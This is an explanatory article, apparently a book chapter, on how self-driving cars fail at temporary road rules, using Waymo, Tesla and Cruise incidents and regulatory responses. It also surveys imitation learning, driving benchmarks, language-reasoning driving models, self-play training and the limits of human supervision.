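| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Installed by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo and the regulators emphasize different parts of the same events. In June, Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified the regulators itself. In November, it stressed that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. The California department pointed out that the latest incidents came after Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar ones in May. The department will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that new measures work.

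The department's argument is stronger. The dispute is about freeway work zones, and Waymo's overall crash record, which may well be good, comes mostly from ordinary driving. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if one in ten ended in a collision, the chance of eleven in a row without one would be about 31 percent.

### Why a car drives between the cones

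On an American freeway with a 65-mile-an-hour limit, federal guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be up to 130 feet apart, which leaves room for eight cars between them. At that speed and spacing, a car passes a cone only every 1.4 seconds. A driver sees the row as a continuous barrier, but software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find plenty of room between them. In the example camera's image, a 70-centimetre cone 100 metres away is 7 pixels high.

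Recognising the cones is not enough. In its June filing, Waymo gave two causes for the entries: the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had "inappropriately" put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both. The second cause is a matter of ranking. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a cost and takes the cheapest. Suppose entering a closed lane costs 100 points and staying close to a truck that is drifting out of its lane costs 30. If the software puts the chance that the cones close the lane at p, it moves over whenever:

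100p < 30

When p, the estimated probability that the other lane is closed, is 0.9, the car stays in its lane. When only two or three distant cones are in view and p is 0.2, the expected penalty for moving over is 20 points, so the car changes lanes. The software is working as designed when it weighs a possible closure against a truck it knows is there, but it chooses wrongly because a penalty of 100 is far too low for hitting a road worker at freeway speed.

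Waymo's June remedy addressed each of these quantities. It improved the recognition of construction zones, which should raise p where a zone exists, and ranked the zones higher among hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be in a zone, which limits the damage if the other two measures fail.

Waymo also changed its operations so that it could identify planned closures in advance and give the cars more remote assistance if they entered one. The Phoenix zones were planned, and a highway department normally knows which lanes it will close, so advance data can reduce how often a car has to interpret cones for itself. The car will still have to do so sometimes, because a crew may start early or close a different lane from the one planned, and closures after crashes aren't planned at all.

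The entries also came in clusters. Of the 24 incidents in spring and autumn, 15 happened on three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes, whereas one human driver missing a closure does not make the next more likely to miss it. A fleet operator can use one car's entry to warn all the others, but it has to detect the entry within minutes and redirect cars that may be only a mile behind.

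### The officer who was hidden from view

One of the November recalls followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

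The car detected a person in the road, recognised an officer and interpreted the gesture correctly, which sounds like the hardest part. It then failed to treat the instruction as still in force.

Software that handles moving objects can easily be built to discard a police officer's order to stop once the officer is out of view. When a tracked object disappears, the software usually keeps an estimate of its position for a short time and then drops it, because a stale estimate soon becomes useless. Suppose it drops an officer, along with the order, after one second without a detection. A 12-metre bus crossing at 5 metres a second blocks the view for about 2.4 seconds. By the time the bus has passed, the car may already be moving because the light is green, even though the officer had overruled the light.

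A police officer's order to stop stands until the officer cancels it or stops directing traffic, even if the officer moves while a passing bus blocks the car's view. The software therefore needs to store the order separately from its record of the officer.

How long a self-driving car should remember an officer's signal depends on the signal. Forgetting a signal to stop can cause a collision, while remembering it too long only holds up traffic. The risks are reversed for a signal to go. If a truck hides the officer just after the officer waves the car through, cross traffic may have started to move by the time the car can go. A reasonable rule would be to remember "stop" until there is clear evidence that it has ended, and to let "go" expire within a second or two.

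It is hard to decide what counts as clear evidence that an officer has finished directing traffic. The officer may walk off, get into a patrol car or hand over to a colleague. A person watching would understand any of these immediately, but a car that recognises none of them will wait at the junction until someone outside the car gives it permission to go.

Hogan lists harder variants, such as a person in ordinary clothes who waves the car through a red light, or an officer who directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. In the first case, the cautious choice is to wait. But after a crash, the person waving may be the only one keeping traffic away from an injured motorcyclist.

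### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The signal is standardised, lit and attached to a large yellow vehicle, so this should be among the easiest temporary rules for software to recognise.

Waymo's cars often recognised a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for one and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released a new version that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved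 the car out of the way.

Each rule made sense on its own, since stopping for a school bus protects children and not blocking a bus is considerate. The software had both rules before August, but the fault appeared only when a seemingly unrelated change to prediction altered how often the second rule applied. The first event Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it.

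NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It asked Waymo about similar incidents in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo corrected the ranking so that a car would stay stopped for the bus, and finished installing the update on 17 November. The company told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

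The Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo filed the recall but kept its cars running because it considered the fixes sufficient. The district said the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

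The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations since May, but the release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. If the earliest of these happened in late spring, those cars must have passed a bus for some other reason, which correcting the August fault might not have fixed.

Waymo vehicles continued to commit school bus safety violations after the fix. The NTSB is investigating one in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar incidents there. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a past recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date when Waymo said the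 remedy was fully installed.

That is compatible with a large improvement, because the faulty software was widely used for only about two months, while the period after the fix was nearly a year. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3. The true figures are not public because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

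Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally. An association of state school-transport directors estimated more than 43 million cases in the 2022–23 school year. The comparison is fair as a measure of relative risk, but it does not excuse the driverless car. Distraction partly explains a person's lapse, whereas the software had detected the bus and stopped before it drove on.

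### Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

The best-known failures at emergency scenes involve driver-assistance systems, which a person is supposed to supervise. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at scenes with emergency responders. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

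By June 2022, the agency had identified 16 crashes into stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, and it upgraded the investigation to cover about 830,000 cars. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene an average of about eight seconds before impact. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 230 metres in that time, far more than it needs to stop. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the collision.

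Some crashes into parked fire engines may have happened because cars ignored radar echoes from stationary objects, but emergency scenes are difficult for other reasons too. Crews often park engines at an angle across a lane to shield themselves, so an approaching car's camera captures the side or a corner instead of the familiar rear view. People walk in the road, and flashing lights change the camera image many times a minute.

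*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured how emergency lights affect car detection, testing seven commercial driver-assistance products, four widely used object detectors and 14 patterns of emergency lighting. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and software discards objects that score below a threshold. With the lights on, the score for a car rose and fell in time with the flashes and sometimes dropped below the threshold.

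Suppose the lights dazzle the camera for a quarter of a second, twice every second. At 30 images a second, the software then misses the car in seven or eight images in a row. If it needs ten consecutive detections before it brakes, it never brakes, even though the car is visible in half the images. Requiring ten detections out of the last twenty would work much better. The researchers instead made the detector more robust, which raised the lowest confidence scores by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

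Their results show that flashing lights can hide a vehicle from a detector, but not that this caused the Tesla crashes. In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update meant to detect emergency lights at night. NHTSA asked why the company had not filed a recall for it.

The eventual recall, in December 2023, focused on the driver instead, adding alerts and checks to just over two million Teslas that were meant to keep drivers' attention on the road. The investigation had broadened by then, and when NHTSA closed it in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes of all kinds. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to have contributed. At the same time, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate, and it soon listed 20 crashes of cars that had received the remedy.

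Better driver monitoring makes sense for a system that relies on human supervision, and it could prevent crashes into many kinds of obstacle. But it doesn't help the car recognise an emergency scene, which a driverless taxi has to do by itself.

### Fire scenes in San Francisco and the new rules

Firefighters in San Francisco complained that driverless taxis got in their way, though such cars seldom ran into parked fire engines. Jeanine Nicholson, the city's fire chief, said the cars were "not ready for prime time". By August 2023 her department had recorded 55 incidents that year involving Cruise and Waymo cars. Cars drove through warning tape towards fallen power lines, stopped in front of engines or came close to running over hoses. In January, firefighters smashed the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses.

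An incident count like this doesn't give a rate, and ordinary drivers block fire engines too. But an officer can get a driver to move by shouting, while firefighters blocked by an empty car had to find a phone number to call or break a window.

On 17 August 2023 a fire engine on an emergency call hit a Cruise taxi with a passenger inside. The taxi had entered the junction on a green light, which a siren overrides. Cruise said the car had detected the siren, but that buildings hid the engine until it was near the junction. The engine was also on the wrong side of the road to get around other traffic, which made its path harder to predict. The car therefore had evidence that the usual rules were suspended, but not enough to determine how to respond. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

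California has since made it easier for officials to direct driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules adopted in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes and keep its other cars out. It must also answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car manually. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

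The electronic boundary is sensible because it avoids most of the tasks the car does badly. The car receives the order as data, and the order stays in force until someone cancels it, so the car does not have to recognise a uniform or interpret and remember a gesture. In two minutes at 25 miles an hour, a car can travel about 0.8 miles, enough to clear a few city blocks if the streets are open.

But the first fire engine usually arrives before anyone has drawn a boundary. Small incidents may be over by the time the message goes out, and a traffic break moves down the freeway with the patrol car. The method is better suited to a large fire, a flood or a city-wide power cut that leaves traffic lights dark than to a minor collision, where an officer will still direct traffic by hand.

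The new rules also allow the department to restrict a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or the weather in which it operates. This gives California an option between doing nothing and withdrawing a permit. The November freeway order was a restriction of this kind, and it left Waymo's service on city streets in place.

### Whether one fix helps with the next case

Waymo reported different causes for its cars' errors at school buses, work zones and the junction. In some of the freeway entries, the software failed to recognise the closure. At the junction, it lost an instruction when the officer disappeared from view, which better cone recognition would not have prevented. At the school buses and in some of the work zones, it detected the warning but gave priority to something else.

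The ranking errors are more worrying because Waymo could have learned from the first. In November 2025 it corrected its software, which had ranked keeping out of a bus's way above staying stopped. Six months later, the software ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of a construction zone. The two corrections may have involved entirely different parts of the program, but the first could have prompted Waymo to search for every other goal that might outrank a temporary prohibition, and if it did search, it missed an important case.

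The June remedy had a similar gap. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen without cones or signs, so the remedy may not have covered the encounter with the patrol car in November, although the right response was much the same as in a construction zone, to stay behind and wait.

The counts before and after the June remedy do not show how well it worked. Waymo's cars made 13 entries between 11 April and 18 May, and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, periods of almost equal length. The rate per mile may have fallen a lot, since Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. But outsiders have neither the mileage nor a count of the closures the cars handled correctly, so they cannot calculate the rate per mile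 or per closure.

Hogan expects Waymo to encounter such situations and solve them one at a time, as people do when they learn to drive. This comparison is too generous to the software, because people can handle some situations they have never seen. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, and it confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He did not need to learn this from an earlier mistake, because he already understood what officers are generally trying to do when they block a road.

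Engineers can program a cruder version of that understanding into the car. When the usual rules may be suspended, the car slows down, does not pass anyone who has authority and stays out of any space that others are avoiding. A car following this rule could have handled the traffic break without recognising it as one. But police cars and cones are common in cities. A car that never passes a patrol car with its lights on will wait behind one that has been parked for an hour, and it will treat a street as closed because of a stray cone at the kerb. Engineers can add exceptions to keep traffic moving, but each one brings back some of the risk.

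As with merging, the balance should differ between roads. A car on a city street can stop quickly if it has misunderstood, so it can make the exceptions. A car on a freeway has less time to correct a wrong guess and may reach people working on foot before it can do so. Delay is the less harmful mistake there, so a car that cannot tell whether a freeway lane is closed should stay out of it.

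## Learning to drive from examples

Engineers cannot write an exception for every parked patrol car and stray cone, but they can record what a car's sensors detect while a person drives and train software to respond as that person did. This is called imitation learning, and one of its early successes was steering along a road.

### The network that watched a driver

Before RALPH, Dean Pomerleau built a steering network called ALVINN. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a version with 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 carried the brightness of a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, 256 carried readings from a laser range finder, and one recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 outputs for different turns, from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed the turn with the strongest output.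 A 46th output supplied the road's relative brightness as an input for the next image.

Training adjusted about 36,600 connections until the outputs matched the examples. Pomerleau used 1,200 computer-drawn images of roads, because collecting real images in every kind of light and weather would have been difficult. After half an hour of training, the network could steer the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre a second, slower than walking pace. Other groups at the university had needed many months to reach similar performance with hand-designed image processing.

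The next version learned from a human driver. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau cut the network to 960 inputs, 5 intermediate units and 30 outputs, and trained it while someone drove the van at about 4 miles an hour. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. It learned to follow a dirt road, a cycle path and a two-lane highway, with separate training for each. ALVINN later ran at 55 miles an hour on highways in light traffic, according to VisionBib's *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*. It also steered from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie on a computer with a tenth of an Apple Watch's processing capacity, as Wiblin and Harris (2021) recount in *#92*.

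Recordings of a good driver don't teach a network how to recover from drifting off course. The driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no images of the van heading for the ditch and no examples of steering back. The trained network will sometimes drift, and the camera then gives it an image unlike any in its training.

Pomerleau's software solved this by making 14 extra copies of each image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course. It moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the recorded steering for each copy so that it would bring the van back. This gave the network examples of recovery without anyone having to drive off course.

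On long straight roads, training on hundreds of nearly identical images could make the network lose its ability to turn, so the software kept a store of 200 images. Each time it added 15 new ones, it removed the 10 that the network already handled best and 5 at random.

Shifting images works for steering because geometry determines both the new view and the correct steering response, but it doesn't determine what a car should do after pulling out in front of a bus.

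### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this lack of recovery examples can do. Suppose a trained driver makes T decisions in a row and, in situations that the expert would have reached, chooses wrongly with probability ε. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as:

εT²

If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, there would be only about εT extra bad decisions per drive. With ε at 0.0001 and T at 1,000, εT is 0.1, or one bad decision every ten drives, while εT² is 100 per drive.

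The difference comes from what happens after the first mistake. With these numbers, about one drive in ten contains a mistake, on average halfway through. If that mistake puts the car in a situation it never trained on, and it gets all 500 remaining decisions wrong, the average over all drives is about 50 bad decisions per drive, half the bound.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes nothing about how the learner behaves outside the situations the expert reached, except that no single decision costs more than 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show quadratic growth, but a lane follower that has learned to steer back to the centre does much better. The bound also becomes useless on long drives. At ten decisions a second, a car makes 36,000 decisions in an hour,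 so the total cost cannot exceed 36,000, but εT² is about 130,000.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It gets the missing examples by letting the learner drive:

1. The expert drives, and the software trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The trained software drives, mistakes included, and records every situation it reaches. The expert can take some of the decisions in the early rounds.
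3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The software adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole collection.
5. The engineers repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

The error rate ε is now measured in situations that the learner itself reaches. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 5 and the other numbers as before, the bound is 0.5 instead of 100.

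Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps from the human player, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., ordinary imitation often left the character stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get away from it.

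The second step is much safer in a simulator, because on a public road it would mean letting a half-trained system make mistakes in traffic. The third step is awkward too, because a person labelling a recording has to choose a steering angle without feeling how the car responds.

### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also match the expert's actions for the wrong reason. Suppose the recorded images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can score well in training by braking whenever the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian ahead. When the network drives the car, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that waits for the light never brakes.

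Pomerleau faced a version of this problem in 1989. The road's brightness relative to its surroundings rarely changes from one image to the next, so ALVINN could have copied its brightness input to its brightness output without using the image. Early in training, he gave that input random values so that copying it wouldn't work and the network had to learn to use the image.

Three decades later, Waymo's researchers found that 30 million examples of human driving did not remove these problems. The network that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained on them in *ChauffeurNet* still could not handle complex situations, even though it did not have to interpret camera images. A separate perception system supplied a processed description of the scene, and another program turned the network's planned path into steering and braking.

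Bansal and colleagues altered some of the recorded trips so that the car went off course, in some cases into a collision or off the road. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and a reward for making progress. Plain imitation measures only how far the network's path is from the driver's, so it treats half a metre towards a wall the same as half a metre towards an empty lane, whereas the penalties made the first error count for more. The improved network handled complex situations in simulation, and tests there indicated that it was responding to the right causes. It also drove a real car.

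### End-to-end models on recorded rare events

An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's public test of such models. In the test, a model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movements, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a path for the next five seconds.

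The test consists of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or furniture on the road. From one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving, software picked out 6,888 miles as candidates, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, or about 0.03 percent of the batch.

In each situation, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's path earns the same score as a rated path if the two are close enough. At 25 miles an hour or more, the model's path must be within 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five seconds. Beyond those limits, the score drops quickly. A path that is 2.16 metres to the side of a 10-point path at five seconds earns 6.3 for that moment. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4.

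Entries with very different designs had similar scores. A small network that used only three front cameras scored 7.54. Two diffusion models, which start from random paths and refine them in steps, scored 7.72 and 7.78. Three models that reasoned in language before choosing a path scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. The best one, Poutine, was trained with the raters' scores as a reward, so its lead may partly reflect practice at this particular test.

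This is an open-loop test, meaning the recording plays on regardless of what the model plans. A path half a metre too close to a parked van can get a full score even if a real car would scrape the van. The model also never has to continue from where its own plan would have put the car, so the test hides compounding errors, as *BLUE* (2026) also points out. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, an older set of recordings, software could do well without any camera images by extending the car's recent movement, so the test rewarded another case of copying the wrong cue.

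### Tests in which the car's actions matter

In a closed-loop test, the car's movements change what its sensors detect next. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) ran seven learned models through such tests on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but the second contains something unfamiliar. An animal might cross in place of a pedestrian, or a cone might stand in the next lane, where the car should ignore it.

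The table shows the percentage of routes that each model completed successfully. The last row is a planner with hand-written rules.

| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| Orion | Six cameras; includes a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | One camera; includes a language model | 79.3 | 55.0 |
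| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| PDMLite-F2D | Exact positions from the simulator | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 percent. The four best did worst when they needed unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting because vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to continue at full speed. All four went from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The picture might fool a camera, but the lidar on TransFuser++ detected a solid surface and the network did not respond to it.

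The rule-based planner's high score shows only that the routes were solvable. It does not prove that rules cope better with surprises, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the planner's rules to cover the new scenes. PlanT 2.0 also received exact positions, yet it lost almost a third of its success rate, so perfect sensing would not have solved the problem. However, the learned models were trained on a fairly narrow set of simulated scenes, and a company with millions of miles of varied recordings may well do better.

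### Models that reason in language

Vision-language-action models build on networks already trained on large amounts of text and images. Such a model receives camera images, the car's recent movements and usually a route, and can write a short explanation before producing a path. Its designers hope that general knowledge will fill gaps in the driving data. For example, a driving dataset may not include a mattress falling off a truck, but plenty of text describes what happens to loose loads.

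The chip company NVIDIA tested one of these models in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and can generate new camera views when the car leaves its recorded path. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model generates an explanation that other cars reached a four-way stop first, then gives way to them. *Training Cars to Reason* reports that in 75 simulated scenarios, the model came too close to other vehicles 11 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a version trained without reasoning data. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each scenario ran once, the difference is about eight close encounters against 13, which could easily be chance.

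Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out on 5 August 2026 with 34 billion adjustable values. Van Weelie (2026), in *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving*, reports that it produces a path, an explanation and a named manoeuvre in one pass, and that it ranked first among nearly 40 models on LingoQA, a test of how well models answer questions about driving scenes. A high score on that test may not mean that a model drives well on unfamiliar routes. SimLingo can also describe driving scenes in words, but it lost more of its success rate on such routes than any of the other camera-based models.

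The written explanation may also differ from the real cause of the car's action. A model could write that it is stopping for a pedestrian when it is copying the car ahead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that explanations can "conceal rather than reveal" how such a model chooses its actions. NVIDIA's researchers rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for explanations that matched its actions. This discourages contradictions, but the model could still write an explanation to fit an action it chose for another reason. A better test is to remove the pedestrian from the image and check whether the car still stops.

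Writing an explanation takes time, and a car moving at 28 metres a second travels 14 metres in half a second. The *BLUE* project added a small switch to an existing model so that it generates language only when doing so is likely to improve the driving. NVIDIA suggests that developers can also use Alpamayo 2 Super away from the road, to teach a smaller model or evaluate that model's plans.

### Generated and reconstructed worlds

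Rare events are scarce in a company's own recordings, but the internet has many dashcam videos of them. Most come from a single camera, and nobody recorded the car's exact path. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that estimates how the car moved from such a video and generates the views that a self-driving car's other cameras would have had, producing a complete training example. Training on these examples made driving models significantly more robust to rare events in closed-loop tests in AlpaSim.

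Some researchers also train a "world model", a network that predicts how a scene will look after the car acts. A planner can use it to compare several manoeuvres before choosing one, or to practise in a generated video. But a realistic-looking video can still misrepresent how the world behaves. If the network generates a flood that is too shallow, for example, a car that practises in it might learn that brown water is safe to cross. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore calls on researchers to report how well these networks predict rare events and how they fail.

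### Practice against copies of itself

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, so it needs no human examples. In self-play, the traffic consists of copies of the learner, so it becomes more skilful as the learner does.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used this method at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran tens of thousands of small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The software received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles, points along the lanes and road edges, stop lines, traffic lights and a destination, and it returned driving commands. It earned reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and lost reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements.

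The researchers varied the size of these rewards between simulated drivers, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. The software also skipped up to 80 percent of its experience, mostly ordinary driving from which it could learn little more. ALVINN's software had similarly discarded the images it already handled best.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days and cost under $8,000, at the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres. Some skills appeared only after extensive training. On a highway with all but one lane blocked, cars in the far left lane could not merge reliably after about 3 million kilometres of training, but every car got through after 90 million.

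The software, trained without any human driving data, beat the previous best results on the closed-loop benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios based on recorded traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the software's fault. In most of the others, simulated traffic drove into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

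In a longer test, the software averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This figure is not comparable with the roughly 829,000 kilometres that American drivers average for each crash reported to the police. Every road user in the simulation ran the same software, with settings that put safety first, and none was distracted by a phone. The software also received the positions of other vehicles as data, so it did not have to find them in camera images. Obstructions were listed as objects too, so it never had to work out whether a row of cones closed a lane.

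Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), an Estonian team that wants to drive a real car this way, trained two networks on a map of the city of Tartu for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Their better-studied network scored 29 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Its collision record was broadly similar to Gigaflow's, but it broke far more traffic rules.

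The simulator penalised cars for running a red light when they crossed the stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. The team treated stop lines as give-way lines, and in 63 tests at these lines, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road 59 percent of the time. Hiding the lines from the software changed the outcome in only one test. The software stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39 percent of tests.

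These results do not refute Apple's, because the Estonian networks were about a tenth of the size, trained on far less simulated driving, and received no reward for giving way at lines or crossings. But the results show that software can learn to avoid collisions without learning the rules people rely on. Two copies of the same software can settle who goes first in any way that works for both, while a human on the main road expects the other car to wait.

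One remedy is to add human examples. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the software for driving like a model of human behaviour, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of recordings of human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the missing perception by training on simulated camera views, and it uses a method based on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning.

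### Whether more data and larger models will be enough

Supporters of scale can point to skills that nobody programmed. Gigaflow's cars learned to merge from a blocked lane through long practice, whereas an engineer writing fixed rules would have had to anticipate the problem. More varied data also helps on real recordings. On a Waymo test of rare situations, extra training on them raised a model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and using all the cameras raised it to 7.30.

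But those gains are small, and the rarer an event is, the more driving it takes to record. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles and a model needs 1,000 examples of it, a fleet would have to drive 10 billion miles to collect them. A simulator can produce 1,000 examples in minutes, but only if someone has thought of the situation or found a video of it, and has correctly modelled how people would react.

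Learned driving models seem to need more varied training, not just larger networks. Gigaflow's network has only 6 million adjustable values, less than a five-thousandth of the number in Alpamayo 2 Super, but it trained on a huge amount of varied driving. Its task is also easier, because it plans without interpreting images. The learned models in *Fail2Drive* had trained on a narrow set of scenes, and more training on the same scenes would probably help them as little as extra laps helped the kart.

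Separate modules let engineers inspect what passes between them, test each one, and add a check that does not depend on the planner. In the blocked-road run, TransFuser++ had detected the vehicle, so a simple program comparing the planned path with the detected objects would have rejected the plan. A similar check on the raw lidar points would have detected the wall.

Explicit rules can fail too. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because the software ranked one sensible goal above another. Some rules are also hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had given way at a line, which most drivers can judge at a glance. A check that stops the car for every solid-looking object will also stop it for a cloud of steam.

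On the evidence of 2025 and 2026, it works best to have learned models interpret scenes and propose paths, and a separate program veto the few actions that engineers can define precisely. These include driving into something solid, crossing a red light by any route, and moving while an order to stop is still in force. Larger models may need the veto less often, but it is still worth keeping because it stays the same from one version to the next, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining, much as an update did to Waymo's cars at school buses.

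## Who takes over when the system cannot cope

When a program rejects a dangerous path, the car has no path to follow, so a person or another system has to decide what the car does next. In driver assistance, the driver is already watching the road and takes over. In conditional automation (Level 3), a warning calls the driver back. A driverless taxi has to stop by itself, and remote staff can help it get moving again.

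### Why people stop watching

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours, much as a radar operator watches a screen, and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Better automation makes supervising a car more like Mackworth's task. A driver whose system needs correcting every 10 miles gets regular practice and reminders. If the system needs correcting only every 10,000 miles, a typical American driver has to act about once a year, after months in which watching the road made no difference.

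An improved system can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors over some distance and its drivers miss 1 percent of them, which causes one crash. Engineers then cut the errors to 10, but the drivers relax and miss 20 percent, which causes two crashes. Further improvement eventually reduces crashes, because there cannot be more missed errors than errors, but a company has to get through the dangerous stage first.

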